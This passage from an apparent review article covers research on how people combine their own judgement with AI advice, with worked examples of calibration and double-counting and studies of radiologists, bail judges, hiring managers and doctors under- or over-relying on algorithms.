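This advantage can disappear when one partner is much weaker. With the same correlations, the formula implies that a machine needs at least 79% of a person's signal strength to help that person more than another person would. If the machine's signal were unrelated to the person's, 42% would be enough. Steyvers and colleagues likewise found that mixed pairs did better only when the difference in accuracy fell within a fairly narrow range.

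Their test was stricter than the field's usual definition of synergy, because a mixed pair had to beat two people and also two machines. But a statistical rule combined the two answers, so the results indicate how much useful information those answers contain. A person with the final say might use less of it.

With a rule of this kind, people can improve a team even when they are less accurate than the AI. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, asked neuroscientists and three Llama 2 language models to tell real research abstracts from copies with altered results. The models were slightly more accurate, but adding a human judgement still improved every combination of models when the rule weighted each answer by how confident the person or model was. When the rule ignored confidence, adding a person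 did not reliably help. Yáñez and colleagues avoided the strongest models then available because a person may have nothing to add to a vastly superior model.

When the gap in accuracy was larger, the gain from teaming almost disappeared. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5-mini with online workers on questions about facts, long documents, reasoning and deception. The model was right 68.9% of the time and the workers' majority answer 49.9%. On 8.9% of the questions, the workers were right and the model was wrong, so a perfect rule for choosing between the two answers would have added 8.9 points. The best rule based on confidence added 0.4 points, reaching 69.3%, and the study was far too small to distinguish that gain from chance. The model was often about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its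 confidence was a poor guide to which answer to choose. The workers were not specialists, and experts might have been right more often where the model was wrong.

### When the person doesn't know how good the AI is

All of these rules drew on past cases with known answers, which someone using a new AI may not have. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) asked when such a person, forecasting a number, can be sure that using the AI's forecast will improve on their own forecast.

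A team's ability to beat its better member depends on whether the person's and the AI's forecasts tend to miss in the same direction. If the AI's forecasts carry some information and tend to be too low when the person's are too high, the person can move a little way towards the AI's forecast and be sure of doing better on average. If both tend to be too high together, moving towards the AI may repeat the person's error. A guaranteed gain is still possible in that case, but only with a more informative AI or a less accurate person.

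Byun and Wilder found that people and GPT-5 models mostly erred in the same direction. The correlation between their errors was 0.22 when they predicted the results of 43 social science experiments and 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events. The higher figure may be unreliable because the human forecasts in that set had an average squared error of 0.514, which is worse than the 0.25 someone would get by answering 50% to every yes-or-no question. The data or the scoring may be unusual.

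The researchers also tried instructing the models to think differently from people. Only one instruction, to reason as a contrarian about the social science experiments, made the correlation negative, and the improvement was small. They compared the results with those of the person alone, so even augmentation is hard to guarantee when the AI's quality is unknown and its errors resemble the person's.

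### Why good probabilities are not enough

In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved that a person and an AI cannot reliably settle their disagreements by stating how sure they are, even if both are perfectly calibrated. A forecaster is calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, of the patients to whom a calibrated doctor gives a 60% chance of being ill, 60% are ill.

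The proof constructs cases on which a given rule fails. The following example does this with a doctor, an AI and 240 patients. The rule is to average the doctor's and the AI's probabilities of illness and diagnose illness if the average is above 50%.

| Patients | Doctor's probability | AI's probability | Average | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60% | 30% | 45% | Ill |
| 20 | 60% | 0% | 30% | Healthy |
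| 70 | 0% | 30% | 15% | Healthy |
| 30 | 30% | 60% | 45% | Ill |
| 20 | 0% | 60% | 30% | Healthy |
| 70 | 30% | 0% | 15% | Healthy |

The doctor and the AI are both calibrated. Of the 50 patients to whom the doctor gives a 60% chance of being ill, 30 are ill. Of the 100 given 30%, 30 are ill, and of the 90 given 0%, none are. The same holds for the AI.

If each judge diagnoses illness whenever their own probability is above 50%, each diagnoses 190 of the 240 patients correctly, or 79%. The average of their probabilities never goes above 50%, so a team that relies on it calls every patient healthy and is correct for only 180, or 75%. Here, averaging two equally good, perfectly calibrated judges does worse than using either one alone.

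Someone who had seen this table could get every patient right by diagnosing illness whenever either the doctor or the AI gives 60% and the other gives 30%. But in another hospital, with a doctor and an AI just as well calibrated, every patient with those two estimates could be healthy, and the rule would misdiagnose all of them.

The theorem covers every fixed rule that turns the stated probabilities into a yes or a no, including majority votes and following whoever is more confident. Only a rule that always follows the same party can never do worse than the less accurate one, except that it is always safe to follow a calibrated party that gives a probability of exactly 0% or 100%. A probability of 95% is not enough, because the party may be right far less often than that in the cases where the other party disagrees.

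This exception supports letting one party normally decide, with the other stepping in only to correct obvious errors. Meehl's broken leg is close to such a case, since a person who knows about the leg can be nearly certain that the professor will stay home.

To decide whether to override the AI, a doctor needs to know how often patients are ill when the doctor's estimate is 60% and the AI's is 30%. Calibration shows only how often patients are ill when the doctor's estimate is 60%, whatever the AI's estimate. Peng and colleagues identify two ways around this problem. One is for the judgements to be independent, but nobody can guarantee that when a person and an AI look at the same case. Treating the AI's advice as independent anyway is called correlation neglect. The other is to learn from past cases in which both judgements and the outcome were recorded.

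The theorem concerns guarantees and does not imply that combining judgements usually fails. Averaging can work well in a particular hospital, but its staff can't know that from the probabilities alone. The proof also applies only to yes-or-no decisions scored by accuracy. If probabilities are scored by squared error instead, averaging them never does worse than the party with the larger error.

Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, analysed systems that send each case to either a person or an AI. Such a system has to identify which of the two is better on each case. If the person relies on information that the system can't observe, such as what they know from years of acquaintance with a patient, the system cannot fully learn to do this, however many past cases it learns from.

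## Under-reliance: overriding the AI when it is right

A team falls below the AI only when wrong overrides outnumber correct ones, so over-reliance can't explain the shortfall.

Some people who wrongly override an AI distrust it. Others believe it, but combine its advice badly with what they already know.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to avoid a formula or program after seeing it make mistakes, even if it makes fewer than people do. The term comes from *Algorithm aversion* (2015), in which Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey ran forecasting experiments. In several, participants used application records to predict how well business students had done. Some participants first saw a statistical model's forecasts and the students' actual results. Everyone then chose whether to stake a bonus on the model's forecasts or on a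 person's. Those who had seen the model's forecasts chose it less often, even if they had seen it do better than a person.

Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019). In one experiment, participants guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, then could revise their guess after seeing another estimate. They moved further towards the same estimate when told it came from an algorithm than when told it came from other people.

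Differences between the experiments explain much of the conflict. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, people who had not watched the model were more willing to choose it. Logg and colleagues also mostly compared advice from an algorithm with advice from other people. When participants instead chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, their preference for the algorithm weakened. National security professionals, who make forecasts regularly, gave the algorithm's advice less weight than other people did, which made them less accurate. A radiologist who works with an AI every day is an expert, compares its answers with their own and eventually sees it fail, so aversion seems more likely in a hospital than in a short online experiment.

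Still, a program's mistakes are evidence about how good it is, and trusting it less after a mistake can improve results. Such distrust is an error only if it goes further than the program's record justifies. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players competed alongside AI teammates, built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A team could mute an AI to stop it from answering on its own. In one match an AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the right answer was "Christ", and its team immediately asked to mute it. The researchers estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs on. The ninth, a strong team, muted too much.

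On other questions, the players agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AIs and then gave a final answer. Together, the players and AIs did better than either did alone. The players missed only 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from a correct suggestion, but 64.5% when one of the AIs agreed with their wrong answer. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes. An AI's agreement is weak evidence if the AI and the person made the same mistake for the same reason.

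### Radiologists with a more accurate AI

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied how experts combine an AI's advice with their own judgement. They recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. The radiologists always saw the X-ray, but the researchers randomly varied whether it came with the patient's clinical history, the AI's estimates, both or neither.

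The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 system trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It gave a probability for each possible abnormality, using only the image. The radiologists gave their own probabilities and said whether each abnormality called for treatment or follow-up. The researchers set the correct answers by averaging the judgements of five experienced chest specialists, who saw both the X-ray and the clinical history.

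The experiment had three versions. In the largest, 159 radiologists each read 60 patients' X-rays once. Another 33 read the same 60 patients' X-rays under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. The remaining 35 read 50 patients' X-rays without the AI and then again with it. The two smaller versions show how a radiologist's judgement of the same patient changed with the AI's help.

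The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. It scored 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A statistical combination of its estimates with the radiologists' own scored 0.88, so using both could improve accuracy. When the radiologists saw the AI's estimates, their own moved 18% closer to the AI's but, on average, no closer to the correct answers. Clinical history, which the AI lacked, did bring their estimates 4% closer to the correct answers.

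The average was flat because gains and losses cancelled out. The AI helped when it predicted with confidence that an abnormality was absent. It did harm when its prediction was uncertain, or when the radiologist was already confident that the abnormality was absent. About 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI, but neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted which ones. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 replication with radiologists by Daniel Martin, who found larger gains among those who were better at judging their own accuracy.

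To see how the radiologists used the AI's estimates, Agarwal and colleagues worked with odds. A probability of 75% is odds of 3 to 1. Someone combining two pieces of evidence correctly starts with the odds from the first and multiplies them by the strength of the second, which is how much more often that evidence appears when the abnormality is present than when it is absent. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and each piece of evidence can then have a weight:

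log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

In the best-fitting version of the formula, the radiologists gave their own judgement a weight of 0.88 and the AI's only 0.26, when both weights should be 1. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect.

Dislike of the AI probably doesn't explain the under-reliance, since only 16% of participants thought the AI was inaccurate. People also give too little weight to information from other people, so the radiologists might have discounted a colleague's opinion in much the same way.

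Automation neglect alone can't explain why the AI sometimes made radiologists less accurate. A radiologist who adjusts their estimate too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the right answer than one who doesn't adjust it. Advice reduces accuracy only when the radiologist adjusts too far or in the wrong direction.

### Counting the same scan twice

Correlation neglect can lead a person to override an AI that is right. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, so the odds of illness are 1 to 9. A doctor sees a shadow on a patient's scan that is six times as common in ill patients as in healthy ones. This raises the odds to 6 to 9, or a probability of 40%, so the patient is probably healthy. An AI reads the same scan, detects the same shadow and also gives 40%.

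The AI's estimate adds nothing, because it is based on the shadow that the doctor has already taken into account, so the correct probability is still 40%. But a doctor who treats the estimate as separate evidence will notice that 40% is far above the usual 10% and multiply the odds by six again. This raises them from 6 to 9 (40%) to 36 to 9 (80%), and the doctor diagnoses the disease.

Of 100 patients with this shadow, 40 are ill and 60 are healthy:

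| Judgement | Odds of illness | Probability | Diagnosis | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 6 to 9 | 40% | Healthy | 60 |
| AI alone | 6 to 9 | 40% | Healthy | 60 |
| Doctor with AI, counting the shadow once | 6 to 9 | 40% | Healthy | 60 |
| Doctor with AI, counting the shadow twice | 36 to 9 | 80% | Ill | 40 |
| The same, with the weights 0.26 and 0.88 | 10 to 9 | 53% | Ill | 40 |

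The doctor and the AI both estimated that the patient was probably healthy, but seeing the AI's estimate led the doctor to override it. The last row, which uses the weights from the radiology experiment, shows that even a doctor who heavily discounts the AI's estimate can conclude that the patient is probably sick.

Double-counting can also push someone's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the AI had given 25% after reading the same scan. That is lower than the doctor's 40%, so it would normally be a reason for the doctor to lower their estimate. But it is higher than the usual 10%, so a doctor who treated it as independent evidence would triple the odds and raise their estimate to 67%.

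The radiologists made this kind of error. When the AI's estimate was between 20% and 60%, their own probabilities rose on average after they saw it, although the correct combination would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by the effect that double-counting should have:

- In 22.5% of readings, it should push the radiologist in the wrong direction. The AI's help moved their probabilities 4.2 percentage points further from the correct answers.
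- In 25.1%, it should push them in the right direction without going too far. Their probabilities moved 9.5 points closer.
- In the other 52.4%, it should push them in the right direction but possibly too far. Their probabilities moved 3.2 points further away.

Weighted by how common they were, these effects almost exactly cancel, which accounts for the flat average.

A formula with both automation neglect and double-counting fitted the data much better than two alternatives without full double-counting. But the researchers did not preregister this part of the analysis, and it infers what the radiologists were thinking from the numbers they gave. The evidence of harm from uncertain AI estimates is stronger, because it comes directly from the randomised comparison and held up under several other ways of setting the correct answers. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the findings apply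 to generative AI. A written answer that lists its evidence might make the overlap easier to notice than a bare probability.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models correlation neglect mathematically. In the model, the harm depends on how good the AI is and on information overlap, the share of the AI's information that the person already has.

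### When nobody learns the right answer

In the radiology experiment, specialists supplied a correct answer for every X-ray, but courts and employers don't have one for every case. A judge who detains a defendant never learns whether that person would have returned to court, and a company never learns how a rejected applicant would have performed. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because the decision determines which cases have a known outcome.

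Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 100 defendants, but a judge releases only 80 and detains the other 20. Ten of the 80 then miss their court date. Following the algorithm would have led to between 10 and 30 missed dates, depending on how many of the 20 would have missed theirs. If none would have, the judge detained 20 people unnecessarily, and if all would have, the detentions prevented 20 missed dates. The court's records would be the same in either case because they don't show what the detained defendants would have done if released.

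### Bail judges who override an algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) estimated the missing outcomes in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. Their data come from a large mid-Atlantic US city and begin in October 2016 (National Bureau of Economic Research, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*). Judges there saw an algorithm's risk score and its recommendation to release or detain, but made the final decision. Their legal task was to release most defendants while limiting misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests.

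The method relies on defendants having come before strict or lenient judges more or less by chance. Suppose one judge releases 80% of defendants with low risk scores, and 10% of those released commit misconduct. Another judge releases 90% of similar defendants, and 11% of those released commit misconduct. Continuing the trend suggests that the misconduct rate would be 12% if judges released everyone in that group. This gives an estimate of the misconduct rate among all the defendants the algorithm would release, including those whom many judges detained.

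Angelova and colleagues then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Otherwise a strict judge would seem better at predicting misconduct just by detaining more people.

Judges' overrides of the algorithm raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, a 15% increase. When overriding, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen at random.

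The successful minority overrode the algorithm about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups of judges had similar political affiliations and years of experience, but the successful judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Their use of facts that the algorithm lacked seemed to set them apart. In a survey, they gave more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less successful judges gave more to demographic factors such as race.

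The less successful judges also put too much weight on weak signs of risk, such as an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they became more likely to detain low-risk defendants. Only a few judges recognised the real exceptions that Meehl called broken legs, while the rest saw exceptions where there were none.

The main figures depend on extending a trend to defendants whom judges did not release. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they extended the trend in several ways and when they used different definitions of misconduct. Their evidence on why judges differed is only suggestive.

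Judges may also override an algorithm for reasons that have little to do with risk. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail decisions made with and without explicit recommendations. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, who may, for example, expect less blame if things go wrong after releasing someone on an algorithm's advice.

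### Hiring managers who override a test

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 companies that had introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An algorithm used the answers to rate each applicant green, yellow or red, with green the best. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they preferred.

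Companies wanted workers who would stay, because they spent weeks on paid training and the median worker in these jobs left after 99 days. Workers hired after companies introduced the test stayed about 25% longer than those hired without it, even though managers could ignore the ratings.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone with a lower test rating while a better-rated applicant went unhired. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made, though some made many more than others. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with 6% shorter employment for the people hired. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more exceptions should have hired better workers.

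Selective labels are a problem here too, because rejected applicants have no employment record. But some applicants whom a manager passed over got a job at the same company in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, although that estimate is imprecise. The gap was clearer when the manager had hired a red first, with passed-over greens staying 14% longer than the red and passed-over yellows 12% longer.

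Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that managers were choosing people who worked faster but left sooner. They could check this only for the workers whose hourly output they knew, about a quarter of the total.

The study's main weakness is that the data do not show who received a job offer. A manager who hired a yellow applicant only after every green applicant had turned the job down would wrongly appear to have overridden the test. The results were similar when the researchers looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, which makes this explanation less likely. The managers did not usually supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues caution that managers' own judgement may be more useful in skilled jobs with complex tasks.

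### A risk score that did worse than the judge

Some algorithms are worse than the people they advise. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a promise to return or to require cash bail. In about half of 1,891 cases, chosen at random, the judge saw a recommendation based on the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that uses age and nine facts about criminal history.

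The judge's decision differed from the formula's recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it. Seeing the recommendation reduced that to 24% but did not make the decisions measurably more accurate. Replacing the judge with the formula would have made the decisions worse, mainly because more people would have had to post bail unnecessarily.

Ben-Michael and colleagues counted a decision as correct if it fitted what the person would have done after release without bail. Researchers can't observe this for people who had to post bail, but randomisation partly solves this selective labels problem. Because cases were randomly assigned to come with or without a recommendation, both groups should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble. If the judge releases ten more of those people without bail in one group, that group must contain ten fewer who had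 to post bail unnecessarily. The researchers can therefore compare the judge's accuracy with and without the recommendation, even though they can't calculate either accuracy on its own.

No cases in the trial were decided by the formula alone, so its results can only be calculated as a range, from the lowest to the highest values that fit the data. Even at the values most favourable to it, the formula would have imposed more unnecessary bail than the judge did.

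The preferred decision-maker could still depend on how bad each kind of mistake is. For new violent crimes, the evidence favoured the judge if an unnecessary bail order counted as at least 0.35 times as bad as a mistaken release. For missed court dates, the threshold was 1.63. Below those thresholds the evidence was inconclusive. It never favoured the formula, even when the researchers counted a mistaken release as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary bail order.

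The researchers also gave the formula's inputs to Llama 3, a language model that Meta released in 2024, and asked it to decide. Like the formula, it would have required unnecessary bail more often than the judge did. Llama 3 is now an old model, and it had only those inputs, while the judge also had the hearing.

These results come from interim data covering about 40% of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method. In the cases where the judge did not see the recommendation, the formula recommended cash bail 36% of the time and the judge required it 25% of the time. The formula's poor results may therefore be partly due to where officials set the cut-off for bail, rather than how well it distinguished risky defendants from safe ones. Angelova and colleagues asked a different question, because they compared judges with the algorithm at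 the same release rate, which removes the effect of the cut-off. A court whose judges often override a harsh score could try raising the cut-off before concluding that either the judges or the score predict badly.

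## Over-reliance: following the AI when it is wrong

The bail judge in Dane County did better than the formula would have done alone because the judge sometimes overrode it. The reason for keeping a person in the decision is that they can override the AI when it is wrong, which a person who over-relies on it fails to do.

Over-reliance can't make a team perform worse than the AI alone, but if the person accepts every AI recommendation, the hospital or court has paid for a review that changed nothing.

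Over-reliance can, however, make a team less accurate than the person alone. In the earlier 1,000-case example, the person working alone would have been right in 75 of the 100 cases that the AI got wrong. If they accept every recommendation, they lose those 75 correct answers but still gain overall, because the AI also corrects 225 of their mistakes. But if the AI were right in only 600 cases, accepting every recommendation would reduce the person's correct answers from 750 to 600.

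### Trust, reliance and agreement

Trust in an AI is only a rough guide to whether people follow its advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which how much people said they relied on an AI had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed its advice. Stated reliance accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour, so a questionnaire is a poor substitute for recording what people do.

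Heavy reliance can also be the right policy. Suppose an AI is right 99% of the time, a person is right 50% of the time, and nothing about a case indicates whether the AI is wrong. The person should follow every recommendation. One in a hundred will be wrong, and accepting it counts as over-reliance, but no other policy would be more accurate. For this reason, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish random errors, which nobody can spot, from systematic errors, which follow a pattern that a person might learn to recognise.

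Accepting an AI's mistake also doesn't always mean that the AI changed someone's mind, as the knee readings showed. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants who saw no explanations overrode only 40% of the AI's wrong recommendations, but they may have already made some of the same mistakes themselves.

### Measuring what the advice changed

Schemmer and colleagues compare people's first and final judgements, leaving out the cases in which the first already matched the AI's advice. They calculate two rates from the rest:

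- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

A person who judged advice perfectly would score 100% on both measures. The radiologists who read the knee scans would score 16% on the first and 91% on the second, because they usually kept their own answer whether it was right or wrong.

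Schemmer and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern in their own experiment. They asked 100 online participants to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, before and after seeing an AI's verdict without any explanation. They chose the reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half. When participants were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer 30% of the time. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 72% of the time. Their accuracy fell from 55.5% to 53.9%, a drop small enough to be chance, though one would expect a drop when the AI is less accurate than the people it advises.

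### Following the AI too often, or in the wrong cases

If people become more willing to accept any advice, their relative AI reliance rises and their relative self-reliance falls, even though they are no better at telling good advice from bad. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it.

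One study defines a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements with the AI in which the person's final decision follows the AI. It then calculates the score of an ideal decision-maker, who sees the case and both answers and always makes the better choice between them. It also calculates the score of a decision-maker who is as skilled as the ideal one but has to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did.

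In the 1,000-case example, the person and the AI disagreed 300 times. The AI was right in 225 of those cases, and the person followed it in 200. If every case contains enough information to show which answer is right, the scores are:

| Decision-maker | Disagreements in which they follow the AI | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 300 | 900 |
| The real person | 200 | 880 |
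| Ideal choice, with the person's reliance level | 200 | 950 |
| Ideal choice | 225 | 975 |

The person falls 95 cases short of the ideal, 25 because they follow the AI too rarely and 70 because they follow it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues call the first shortfall reliance loss and the second discrimination loss. They divide each by 75, the most cases that a team could gain over its better member in this example, to get losses of 0.33 and 0.93.

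By this definition the person under-relies, with a reliance level of 67% when the ideal is 75%. But the person gave up a right answer in 35 of the 75 cases where only they were right. Researchers who reported only those 35 cases would conclude that the problem was over-reliance. A general warning to trust the AI less could make things worse, because this person already follows it too rarely.

Guo and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues. Participants answered questions from the US law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. They followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. The ideal decision-maker in this analysis effectively knows the right answer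 to every question, so some of that loss may have been unavoidable. Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a more cautious method that groups similar cases.

### Radiologists who see a wrong suggestion

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies of reliance, 20 of which tested novices. Experts might be harder to mislead, and several experiments have tested this with doctors.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Researchers first described it in aviation. The bias can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation, or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

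For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, the standard scale for breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next. A supposed AI system suggested a category for every image. Its first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table also includes the radiologists' average experience with mammograms, from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

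| Average experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 13 months | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| About 11 years | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

Nobody read the mammograms without the suggestions, so these figures do not measure how many right answers the suggestions turned into wrong ones. Correct suggestions may have raised the first percentage in each row, and the second includes images that the radiologists would have misjudged anyway.

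The experiment also fits the rule that over-reliance alone cannot make a team less accurate than the AI. If the rates in the table applied to the 40 test images, the least experienced group got about 62% right, the middle group 64% and the most experienced 71%. The supposed AI alone got 70%. The two less experienced groups did worse than the AI because they also changed about a fifth of its correct suggestions.

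*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, objects mainly that the AI in the experiment was simulated, that no patient's care depended on the answers, and that 12 errors in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would make. Sánchez concludes that the experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how large the effect is in routine screening. A more accurate system would mislead radiologists in fewer cases overall, but it might also make them less wary, so that they accept a larger share of its mistakes.

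A smaller experiment that Sánchez describes did include unaided readings. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without an AI's prompts. Among the cancers that the AI missed, the readers typically found 71% when working alone but only 39% with the AI. Eye-tracking offers a possible explanation, since readers looked less often and for less time when the AI had wrongly raised no alarm, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The researchers deliberately filled the test with AI errors, so this study doesn't show how often such misses happen in practice either.

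Sánchez cites an experiment in which doctors received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount under both labels. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general difficulty in resisting advice when unsure.

Doctors don't always accept a computer's mistakes. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary drugs in 10%.

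### Wrong advice from a language model

A language model usually gives its recommendation as written reasoning, which gives a doctor more to check than a category alone. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan, tested whether doctors caught errors in such recommendations. The 44 participants had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. In mid-2025, they had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did so, NEJM Clinician reports. For half of the doctors, chosen at random, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

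Doctors who could see the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who saw error-free ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group also named the right diagnosis as their first choice in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the second. Only half of the first group's cases contained an error. If the two groups did equally well on the rest, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases that had them.

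The trial shows that 20 hours of training and the freedom to ignore the AI were not enough to protect doctors from wrong advice. It can't show whether the misled doctors did worse than they would have done alone, because the comparison group had good advice instead of no advice. Sánchez points out that it also doesn't show that training is useless, because there was no untrained group.

More specialised training may reduce over-reliance. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast-imaging reports, each with an "AI estimated malignancy risk". Each resident saw sensible estimates for some cases and wrong ones for others. Residents in their first three years recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was sensible and 45.3%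 when it was wrong. For cancers, their score fell from 92% to 48%. Residents in their fourth or fifth year, who had completed a rotation in breast radiology, scored 90.7% with sensible estimates and 89.3% with wrong ones.

The residents rated their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5. Senior residents typically gave the wrong estimates a 1, while juniors gave them a 3. The seniors also distrusted the correct estimates.

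Experienced doctors did much better here than in the mammography experiment, but the AI's estimates were probably easier to check. The residents read reports that already described what the images showed, and the wrong estimates differed from the sensible ones by at least 33 percentage points. A radiologist with an ambiguous image and a slightly wrong suggestion has less evidence that the suggestion is wrong. The study was also small, and two radiologists decided the correct answers by consensus because the patients were invented and had no biopsy results.

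### What makes people stop checking

People tend to check an AI's answer when they expect checking to be worth the effort. Raees and Papangelis report that people over-rely on AI less when a mistake would matter, such as sending an unprofessional email to a boss, than when little is at stake, such as in judging the tone of a tweet.

Checking seems less worthwhile when errors are rare. If an AI is wrong once in 200 cases, someone who checks every answer will confirm 199 correct ones for each mistake they could find. In the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Thomas Dratsch warned that automation bias may be a concern in mammography screening because the work is repetitive and highly standardised. Experiments in which a third or half of the advice is wrong are of little use for studying this problem.

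The harder an answer is to check, the more people defer to it, according to research cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Sánchez suggests that this may be why AI has helped doctors more with images than with open-ended diagnosis. A doctor can quickly inspect a region an AI has marked on a scan, but checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this explanation directly.

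Tight time limits leave people less time for this checking. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 77 people to take a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip with a chatbot. They planted believable errors in the chatbot's answers and set the time limits so that participants would need its help. They recorded every click, scroll and keypress.

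Participants who let more errors through tended to skip the instructions, copy whole passages and keep returning to the chatbot's answer. Some hesitated and asked the chatbot follow-up questions, but accepted the error anyway. Participants who let fewer errors through read the task carefully first and edited what they pasted. Everyone worked under the same time limits, so the study can't show how much of this behaviour came from the lack of time.

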